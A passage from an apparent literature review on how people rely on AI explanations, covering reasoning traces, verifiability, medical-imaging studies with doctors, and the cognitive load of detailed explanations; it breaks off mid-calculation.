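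Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82), and the verdict affected trust more than the flaws did. The researchers made half of the verdicts match the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios and half contradict it. With clean reasoning, average trust was 4.45 for a matching verdict and 1.97 for a contradicting one. When the reasoning included an invented detail but the verdict matched, average trust was 3.02, still higher than for clean reasoning with a contradicting verdict.

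Participants also reported errors in clean reasoning more often when the verdict contradicted the label (27%) than when it matched (4%). Some of these reports may be reasonable, since a reader can fairly suspect an error in an argument for a wrong conclusion without being able to locate it. The labels are also only the majority view of the people who wrote them, so "wrong" is less definite here than in a calculus problem.

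In Park and colleagues' study, contradictions and invented details in the reasoning each lowered trust by about a point, so their claim that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless" of flaws is too strong. Missing steps lowered trust much less, and most people didn't notice them. People who missed a flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as people who read clean reasoning, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. The researchers could not assign people to notice flaws, so the low ratings may partly come from people who already disagreed with the verdict and looked harder for mistakes.

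Missing steps may also be the most common flaw in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning from six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56–68% of cases. Not all of these omissions would mislead readers, because some steps are obvious enough for every reader to fill in.

#### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Participants reported errors in 50% of cases when it used words like "might" and "perhaps", but in only 41% when it used words like "clearly" and "definitely". The wording had no significant effect on trust or agreement. The researchers conclude that confident wording makes people examine reasoning less critically.

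These percentages appear to include the clean cases. They average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did hide some real flaws. But the overall figure can't show whether people became worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning or more willing to accept both.

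Park and colleagues had no group that saw only the answers, so their experiment shows how people respond to flaws in visible reasoning, but not whether seeing the reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer.

#### Learning from feedback

Feedback helps people learn which AI assistants to trust, but an assistant they know is unreliable can still persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often AI assistants persuaded people who had at first disagreed with them. Over four rounds with feedback, a helpful assistant's success rate rose from 80% to 95%, while an unhelpful assistant's fell from 56% to 35%. People recognised that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong, yet in a final round it still persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with it, significantly more than expected by chance.

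### What does the explanation add to the prediction?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's answer before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, in which the students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation.

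The explanation made people more confident in their answers without making the answers more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start and 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation (p = 0.010 for the last change).

The explanation didn't make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, either. In cases where people had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, they were right 65% of the time before and 62% after. The study is small, and people had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds again.

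A second experiment avoided this by showing everything at once to separate groups of 20 people. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. People without AI solved 25% of the puzzles, and groups with AI solved 54% to 61%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference to accuracy.

When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the probabilities. The explanations may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers, but the differences among the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

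#### A different result for verbal reasoning

Written explanations worked much better on LSAT questions, which ask people to analyse short arguments. Cohen and colleagues assigned 80 students to four displays. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten questions.

| Display | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
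| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with every other display (p < 0.001). People also became better at correcting the AI's mistakes, so persuasion alone can't explain the improvement. They outperformed the AI, which would have scored 60% by itself. But when the AI was wrong, they still failed to find the right answer more than half the time.

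The paper gives the same overall test result (H = 22.30) for accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The pairwise tests support the finding on accuracy, but the improvement in correcting mistakes is less certain.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are better suited to explaining a verbal argument than to explaining a grid of shapes. A reader can compare an explanation directly with the sentences in an LSAT question, but has to translate a description like "the inner shape rotates" back into a picture. This is plausible, though the experiments also used different models and explanations.

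### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper's standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a user has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because there may be another way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

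Contributions rarely allow this kind of check. A display can highlight the positive words that led a model to call a film review positive, but the reviewer may have gone on to say that the film was terrible. Fok and Weld call such an answer "plausible but wrong". A bad explanation doesn't prove the answer wrong either, since a model can be right for the wrong reason. A user who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even a more careful user has to solve the problem from scratch.

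#### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, for example with a path drawn through a maze or a passage that answered a factual question. All five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

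The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, when it is easy to decide that a successful explanation must have been verifiable. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the user, the task and the layout, which makes their argument hard to refute unless researchers measure verifiability beforehand. Researchers could, for example, time how long people take to check an answer with and without its explanation, then see whether the time saved predicts better decisions.

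Fok and Weld classify the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study of LSAT logical reasoning as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that study, and people who saw them scored 55.5%, less than the AI's 60%, which fits the classification. But people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations for the same questions scored 72.5%. Nobody measured whether the newer explanations were easier to verify or helped in some other way.

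#### Applying the argument to the other results

The argument fits the fact-checking study well. The AI's steps gave its conclusion about each fact but no new evidence, because the people who saw only the final advice had already read the same documents. The steps could therefore make the AI more persuasive without making its answer easier to check.

One true claim, about the Wampanoag chief Adrian Haynes, contained three facts, but the documents did not settle one of them. Among people who saw only the AI's correct advice, 80% accepted the claim. Only 50% of those who judged each fact themselves accepted it, probably because they could not confirm the unsettled fact.

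Park and colleagues' moral questions have no answer that a reader could verify, so it isn't surprising that people relied on their own opinion of the verdict. This reasoning explains the visual puzzles less well, because a written rule can in principle be checked against the shapes, yet the explanations didn't help. Perhaps checking took too much effort, but this, like the point about the moral questions, is an interpretation made after the fact.

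Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not verify, so by Fok and Weld's argument, the traces should not have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The traces appeared to help somewhat, even when participants said they could not solve the problem. In those cases, 59% of judgements were correct with traces and 47% with the answer alone. If the improvement is real, people may be able to spot a bad argument without being able to construct a good one. The samples are too small for this result to count against Fok and Weld's argument.

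#### Showing the alternatives

Fok and Weld also make a directly testable prediction. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest path. Drawing a path to the recommended exit won't help much, because the user can't tell whether another exit is closer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help, because the user can compare their lengths.

Most decomposed explanations show only the parts behind the chosen answer. For instance, a reasoning trace may give good reasons for a diagnosis without showing that another diagnosis fits worse. Reward bars for every possible action are closer to the three-path display, and so are arguments for and against an answer if they address its actual weaknesses.

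Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* recommends Fok and Weld's approach for complex visual tasks and factual questions. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

#### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. They therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, in which accepting any wrong answer is over-reliance, from strategy-graded reliance, in which it is over-reliance only if the person lacked good reason to expect the AI to do better.

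In the fact-checking task, people who did the steps themselves overrode an average of about 1.0 of the three wrong pieces of advice and about 1.4 of the seven right ones, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

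## What changes when doctors see the parts of a diagnosis?

Doctors who see the parts of an AI's diagnosis are only slightly more accurate than doctors who see its answer alone. In three recent studies of skin and eye images, seeing the parts raised doctors' accuracy by one to three percentage points, and only one of these gains was statistically significant. Dermatologists also reported more confidence and trust when they saw the parts, and a small group of eye doctors worked faster.

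### Why doctors are a separate test

Most participants in the experiments on birds, loans and fact-checking had no special training in the task. Doctors could benefit more from seeing the parts of a prediction, because users need relevant knowledge to catch a model's errors. If a model diagnoses melanoma partly because of black dots near the edge of a mole, a dermatologist can look for the dots and judge whether they matter, while most patients could do neither. But a specialist may have already noticed the dots, and then the explanation adds nothing.

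Expert knowledge can mislead a doctor when a display marks a region without naming what the model found there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) explain that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious sign in the marked region will assume the model used it, although the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. Naming the sign the model used removes some of this guesswork.

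Experts often disagree about the signs, too. The researchers asked doctors to choose from a list the signs that explained their diagnoses, then compared the choices:

overlap = 2 × (signs in common) / (total signs in both selections)

When two doctors looked at the same image, the signs they chose had an average overlap of only 0.28, about the same as between a doctor and the model (0.27). For comparison, the overlap would be 0.4 if one doctor chose three signs, another chose two and they shared one. One dermatologist may therefore confirm a displayed sign that another would reject.

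### Three rounds of melanoma diagnosis

In the main experiment, 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists, distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They diagnosed the same 14 lesions in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the model's answer in the second, and in the third also saw named signs and their locations. Seven of them joined only in the second round.

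The model looks for signs such as grey patterns or white lines and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The named signs are therefore steps in the calculation, like the boxes in the sparrow display. Their locations come from a heatmap, which the researchers had trained to match regions dermatologists marked. Two dermatologists who advised on the display found that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion, so the researchers drew outlines instead.

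| Round | Accuracy | Confidence (1–10) | Trust in the AI (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% | Lower than with the answer | Not applicable |
| AI's answer | 72.3% | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Answer, named signs and locations | 73.2% | 7.8 | 7.0 |

Accuracy here is the average of the doctors' accuracy on melanomas and on moles. It rose by 6.1 points after the doctors saw the AI's answer (p < 0.0001), and by another 0.9 points after they also saw the signs and locations (p = 0.34). In the third round, 52 doctors did better than in the second, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The doctors were still less accurate than the model, which scored 81% by itself.

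The doctors also agreed with the model slightly more often when they saw the signs (79.5% vs. 77.1%, p = 0.009). When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11, so the signs could have increased over-reliance considerably or not at all.

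#### How much did confidence and trust rise?

Chanda and colleagues report that the signs increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both highly significant. But each rating rose by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, or 3.5%, when the paper's averages for certain and uncertain predictions are combined.

The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to increases from low ratings. Suppose a doctor's rating rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another. The changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

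Trust depended much more on whether the doctor agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of moral questions. When the doctor and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if they had chosen similar signs (correlation 0.23).

This was not true for moles (correlation −0.10), perhaps because of how one annotator labeled them. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training data had labeled most moles "melanoma simulator", and this was also the model's most common explanation for a mole. Many participants disagreed with it. A display can thus pass on one expert's labeling habits to every doctor who uses it.

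#### The same lesions in the same order

All the doctors went through the three rounds in the same order, so practice could explain part of the improvement in each round. They also had to choose and outline signs in the first round but not in the later ones, so the AI's answer may not account for all of the improvement between the first two rounds. In the third round, doctors also saw whether the evidence for each sign was strong or weak, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the signs' names, their locations and the stated certainty.

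It still has an advantage over Furby and colleagues' study of 12 dermatology specialists, which had no answer-only condition.

### Following the doctors' eyes

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a similar display, found a statistically significant gain in accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the AI's answer alone and then with the answer and signs. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or less than half an extra correct diagnosis per doctor on average. Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

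Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that named signs help doctors diagnose more accurately. However, the doctors again always saw the signs in the second round, about three weeks after they had first seen the same lesions. The researchers cite studies showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes memory a less likely explanation. The doctors could still have become better at the task or at using the AI, which the researchers could have tested by giving half of them the signs first. The study also had no round without AI, so we can't tell how much the AI's answer itself helped.

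The researchers suggest several reasons for finding a clearer benefit than in 2024. The model was more accurate, the display showed only its most confident explanation, and doctors no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. All of these changed at once, so the study can't show which mattered. The two results may not conflict, since gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are both small.

The newer model's explanations may also be less faithful. The model has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so that it could also learn from images without annotated signs. The signs no longer seem to determine the diagnosis, so a doctor who finds that one is wrong has less reason to doubt the diagnosis than with the earlier model.

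#### Did the signs increase cognitive load?

The researchers estimated cognitive load by counting fixations, the brief moments when the eyes rest on one point. They used webcams for some doctors and a dedicated eye tracker for 25 others.

| Fixations per image | AI's answer | Answer and signs |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Doctor disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

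Doctors made two or three more fixations per image when they saw the signs. They may have thought harder, but the screen also had more to look at, and the study had no workload questionnaire to help separate the two explanations. Doctors made five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, with either display. They plausibly look again when the AI contradicts them, though difficult lesions could cause both the disagreement and the extra looking.

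### Boxes on the retina

Marked regions saved time in a study of diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina. Its early signs include tiny bulges in the blood vessels and small bleeds, which are easy to overlook in a photograph. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a model that divides the photograph into small overlapping patches. It scores each patch separately and then takes the average:

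score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Here eᵢ is the evidence for disease in patch i, and N is the number of patches. During training, a penalty keeps most of the scores eᵢ close to zero. The display draws up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. These boxes are faithful because the model computes its answer from the patch scores, but they leave out the remaining patches. They also don't name what they contain, so an ophthalmologist has to recognise a bleed or a bulging vessel without help.

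Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions. A third showed healthy eyes, a third mild disease and a third moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 75%.

| | No AI | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
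| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The prediction raised accuracy by 14.7 points (p = 0.0001) but saved no time. The boxes added only 2.8 points, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, but reduced the time per photograph by 4.2 seconds, or 26% (p < 0.0001). Doctors may have worked faster because the boxes showed them where to look first.

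#### Did the boxes help with mild disease?

The paper concludes that the boxes are most useful for difficult cases. For mild disease, doctors with boxes did significantly better than doctors without AI (p = 0.0003), while doctors with only the prediction did not (p = 0.096). But the effect of adding the boxes is measured by the difference between the two AI conditions, which was about 12 points and not significant (p = 0.13). The boxes could have a real and valuable benefit, but six readers are too few to establish it.

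The boxes were also less precise for mild disease. In photographs where three ophthalmologists had marked the lesions, 97% of the boxes contained a lesion when the disease was moderate, and 78% of them did when it was mild.

Djoumessi and colleagues also conclude that the model's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions. The doctors' accuracy on photographs that the model got wrong did not differ significantly between the three conditions. There were only 15 such photographs per condition, or 90 judgements, so the study could easily have missed moderate harm.

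#### Authors among the readers

Three of the six readers had helped write the paper and had also marked the lesions used to check the boxes. They didn't know the correct diagnoses in the reader study, but they knew its purpose. A reader who expects the boxes to save time may work faster without meaning to.

The paper doesn't report varying the order of the conditions or specify whether doctors saw the same photographs in each one. If the boxes came last, practice could partly explain why doctors were faster with them. Doctors were no faster with the prediction alone than without AI, which is some evidence against this. The analysis also treats the judgements as independent, although they came from only six people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

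Unlike the dermatologists, these doctors did not become more confident. Their average confidence was 3.8 out of 5 without AI, 3.7 with the prediction and 3.6 with the boxes.

### Heatmaps and named signs on prostate scans

Three small studies of prostate MRI seem to favour naming the signs behind a diagnosis over showing a heatmap. Radiologists assess suspicious areas on these scans with PI-RADS, a standard scoring system that specifies which features to look for in each part of the prostate. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a useful explanation should refer to these features.

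In their systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) compare the three studies. Gulum and colleagues found in a 2022 study with ten radiologists that heatmaps did not improve lesion detection. In a second study by Gulum's group, in 2024, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly. Seven radiologists who used an interactive system with PI-RADS features responded more favourably. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

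The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the review leaves out a result from the second heatmap study. That study, *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024), also reports that explanations improved performance by up to 20%. This figure needs caution too, because it is the best result among several methods, and each radiologist saw only four scans per method. With 40 judgements for each method, eight more correct answers would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points.

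The researchers also withheld the model's prediction to avoid biasing the radiologists. They then asked the radiologists how well each heatmap showed why the model had made that prediction, which is hard to judge without knowing what it was. Some of the poor ratings may be due to this design.

*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023), the study of PI-RADS features, gave readers both the model's classification and its reasons. With this help, non-experts were more confident about ambiguous lesions (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4) and finished 58 seconds sooner. Experts confirmed 80% of the model's explanations. But the study had no condition in which readers saw only the classification, so these gains could have come from the classification rather than the reasons. The three studies therefore don't show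 that named signs work better than heatmaps, although the idea is reasonable and worth testing by comparing the two with the same radiologists and scans.

### Do specialists or beginners benefit more?

The evidence on experience is inconsistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, doctors who were more involved in examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from the signs (correlation 0.20). In the eye-tracking study, the gain was not clearly related to years of experience (correlation −0.08).

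*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2023) showed chest or other X-rays, with and without annotations, to 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. The annotations significantly improved accuracy among the internal and emergency medicine doctors (p = 0.042) but not among the radiologists (p = 0.12).

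One possible explanation is that a part helps only if the doctor can recognise it but might otherwise miss it. An emergency doctor may recognise a fracture once an annotation marks it, while a radiologist would have found it anyway. By contrast, technical terms for patterns in a mole may help only doctors who already know the terms. None of these studies tested this directly.

### What doctors report and what researchers measure

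In the wider literature, doctors often report favourably on explanations, but there is less evidence that explanations improve their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies of medical-image explanations, with 861 clinicians in total. 65% of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34.

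The count for decisions mixes the effect of explanations with that of AI answers. One of the review's examples of improvement is a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer alone, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap made no significant difference.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. Of the 51 studies in the review, only six explicitly tested whether explanations help protect doctors from it, and two found a benefit. The review also describes a separate experiment in which Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with listed attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

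Doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In one reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that higher trust is not a benefit by itself, because trusting a wrong answer can harm a patient.

The only benefits researchers have measured directly are a small gain in accuracy from named skin signs and faster reading of retinal and prostate images. The accuracy result needs to be confirmed in a study that varies the order of the displays. Only the retinal study separated the time saved by seeing the parts from the effect of seeing the model's answer. The findings on confidence, trust and usefulness come from doctors' own reports. The review found almost no evidence about patient outcomes.

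## How much detail can people use, and what effort does it take?

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts in a picture when a display listed 32 concepts than when it listed 8, and the longer list didn't help them predict the model's output. Extra detail also takes time and mental effort to read, and a bad layout can greatly increase that effort even when the number of parts stays the same. For developers, decomposed explanations can require labels, reduce accuracy or lengthen the text.

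### Lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Explanations made of concepts can be long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes one for a picture that a network labelled "bedroom". It lists 37 weighted concepts, from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower.

The researchers recruited 125 online workers to find out how many concepts people can use, and gave each of them one of four displays. Three displays listed 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The fourth showed ten example pictures that the model had given the same label, instead of concepts. Each person looked at ten photographs and tried to work out which of four labels the model had chosen. People with a list of concepts first marked which ones they could see, and the program updated each label's score as they did so.

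| Display | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Model's label predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | Not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept displays, a participant's prediction was the label that scored highest given the concepts they had marked. The researchers used only photographs for which a perfect set of marks would produce the model's label, so any wrong label came from mistakes in marking the concepts. This happened in more than a third of cases.

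People took 2.7 times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, so they spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept instead of 2.2. Recognition may have dropped because they rushed, or because the longer lists included small objects that are harder to notice. If small objects contributed, overload explains only part of the drop.

People shown the concept displays predicted the label correctly three to five percentage points more often than people shown the example pictures. That difference could easily be due to chance, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only about 30 people. People shown the example pictures also took much less time.

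Participants then learned how often explanations of each length matched the model's predictions, and chose how many concepts they wanted to see. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32, but this limit comes mostly from people's preferences. Recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts, and nobody tried the task with more than 32.

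### Displays that are hard to read

The number of parts in an explanation is only one source of difficulty. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) tested how people apply if-then rules about the food or medicine that would suit imaginary aliens. People had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to read the rules to answer. Longer sets of rules added around 10 seconds to an answer, while newly defined concepts added around 20. A new concept might be a name for a certain combination of weather and mood, and readers have to look up and remember its meaning whenever another rule uses it.

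None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. Someone with a queue of cases to get through might work faster and make more mistakes.

Detail can also distract people from something they would otherwise notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two or all eight of these facts, and only some participants could see the weight it gave each one.

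People who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared, so the weights seem to have drawn attention away from the apartment itself. People who saw eight weights also did worst at predicting both the model's price and the real price, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

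A display that is quick to read may still be a poor choice for the user's question. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compared three displays of a house-price model: a bar for each feature, a line graph for each feature, and a combination of bars and a few simplified graphs. People read the bars and the combined display faster than the full set of graphs, but they were least accurate with the bars when asked how much the price would change if a feature changed. Readers have to multiply to get that answer from a bar, whereas they can read it directly from a line graph.

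Participants rated the mental effort about the same for all three displays, even though reading times differed. This may be because each person saw only one display and had nothing to compare it with. Self-reported effort alone could therefore miss a real difference between two designs.

These results also apply only to people who read charts well. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study, only 398 (21%) passed its chart-reading test. A bank that shows contribution charts to all its applicants would also have to serve people like the other 79%.

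### Reasoning traces that help models but tire readers

Reasoning traces that are good for training a model can be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They used four kinds of training text: raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of these traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Training on the raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

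The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, to read five examples and rate them.

| Text | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Later explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's correct reasoning | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

Readers found the raw traces hardest to follow and most demanding. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings they report medians, but they are probably averages, because the median of 25 whole-number ratings can't be 4.65. The only difference they tested for significance was between the raw traces and the program's reasoning, and it was significant on every measure.

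They conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. This would reduce the reading effort, but a separate explanation may not be faithful. The ratings show that summaries are easier to read, but nobody in this study had to find a mistake, so the ratings don't show whether summaries keep the details a user would need to reject a wrong answer.

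#### Giving the trace chapters

Another approach keeps the whole trace but organises it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends a raw trace to a second language model, which divides it into up to four phases, such as defining the problem and checking the first solution, and writes a short summary of each. The user first sees only the phases and can click to open the smaller stages inside them, then the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks and the other places them along a timeline.

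Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text, each with a different problem. Their median workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, was 20.5 for the raw text, 12.5 for the blocks and 15.0 for the timeline. Only the difference between the blocks and the raw text was significant. One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters", and all but one preferred one of the visual versions.

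Participants also wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with the visual versions. They estimated how much of the trace the model used to check its work far more accurately, with a median error of 0.3 percentage points for the blocks and 14.6 for the raw text. This difference is weak evidence of better understanding, because the visual versions displayed the percentage.

The visual versions didn't save a significant amount of time. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring an unfamiliar display, or that clicking and opening boxes took as long as scrolling. The visual versions also didn't help people judge whether the answer to a problem, such as the sum of 48 and half of 48, was right. With the raw text, 17 of the 18 were already correct, so there was almost no room for improvement.

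#### Steps that make sense alone

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a structured display on harder judgements. A language model repeated in each reasoning step any facts that step needed, so that readers could check it without remembering the rest. Users could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on, or correct a step and have the model continue from there. The analysis covered 80 people, who each judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong.

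| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correct judgements | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

People rated the structured display as significantly easier and more useful, but they performed no better with it and, if anything, worse, though neither difference in performance was significant. The correction figures cover only people who had recognised at least one mistake, who were 13 of the 37 users of structured steps and 24 of the 43 users of ordinary steps.

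Even the ratings are a little less certain than they look, because Schröppel used one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction. I estimate from the published test statistics that an ordinary two-sided test would give about p = 0.09 for usefulness.

Length is a likely reason for the disappointing performance. Each step repeated information so that it could stand alone, which gave readers more text to get through. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure, but this is unconfirmed because the study didn't measure cognitive load. In the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, extra work on the evidence increased mental effort without improving decisions.

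### When is checking worth the effort?

People may ignore an explanation because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

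Highlighting the path did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, probably because people could easily solve these mazes alone or check the suggested exit without a highlighted path. In large mazes, which take effort to solve, people who saw a highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit.

The format also mattered. Some participants received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They had to trace each word on the maze, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong suggestion, although that is a very small group.

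People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to receive an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, a difference worth about 2 cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, not simply a fixed human bias. Their results support this for mazes, but the explanations were unusually easy to check. Whenever an answer was wrong, its explanation contained an error that anyone could see, such as a path crossing a wall. Contribution charts are rarely so easy to check.

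#### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the number of parts affects the value of checking:

average gain = (error rate × cost of an error × share of errors caught) − (number of parts × time per part × cost of time)

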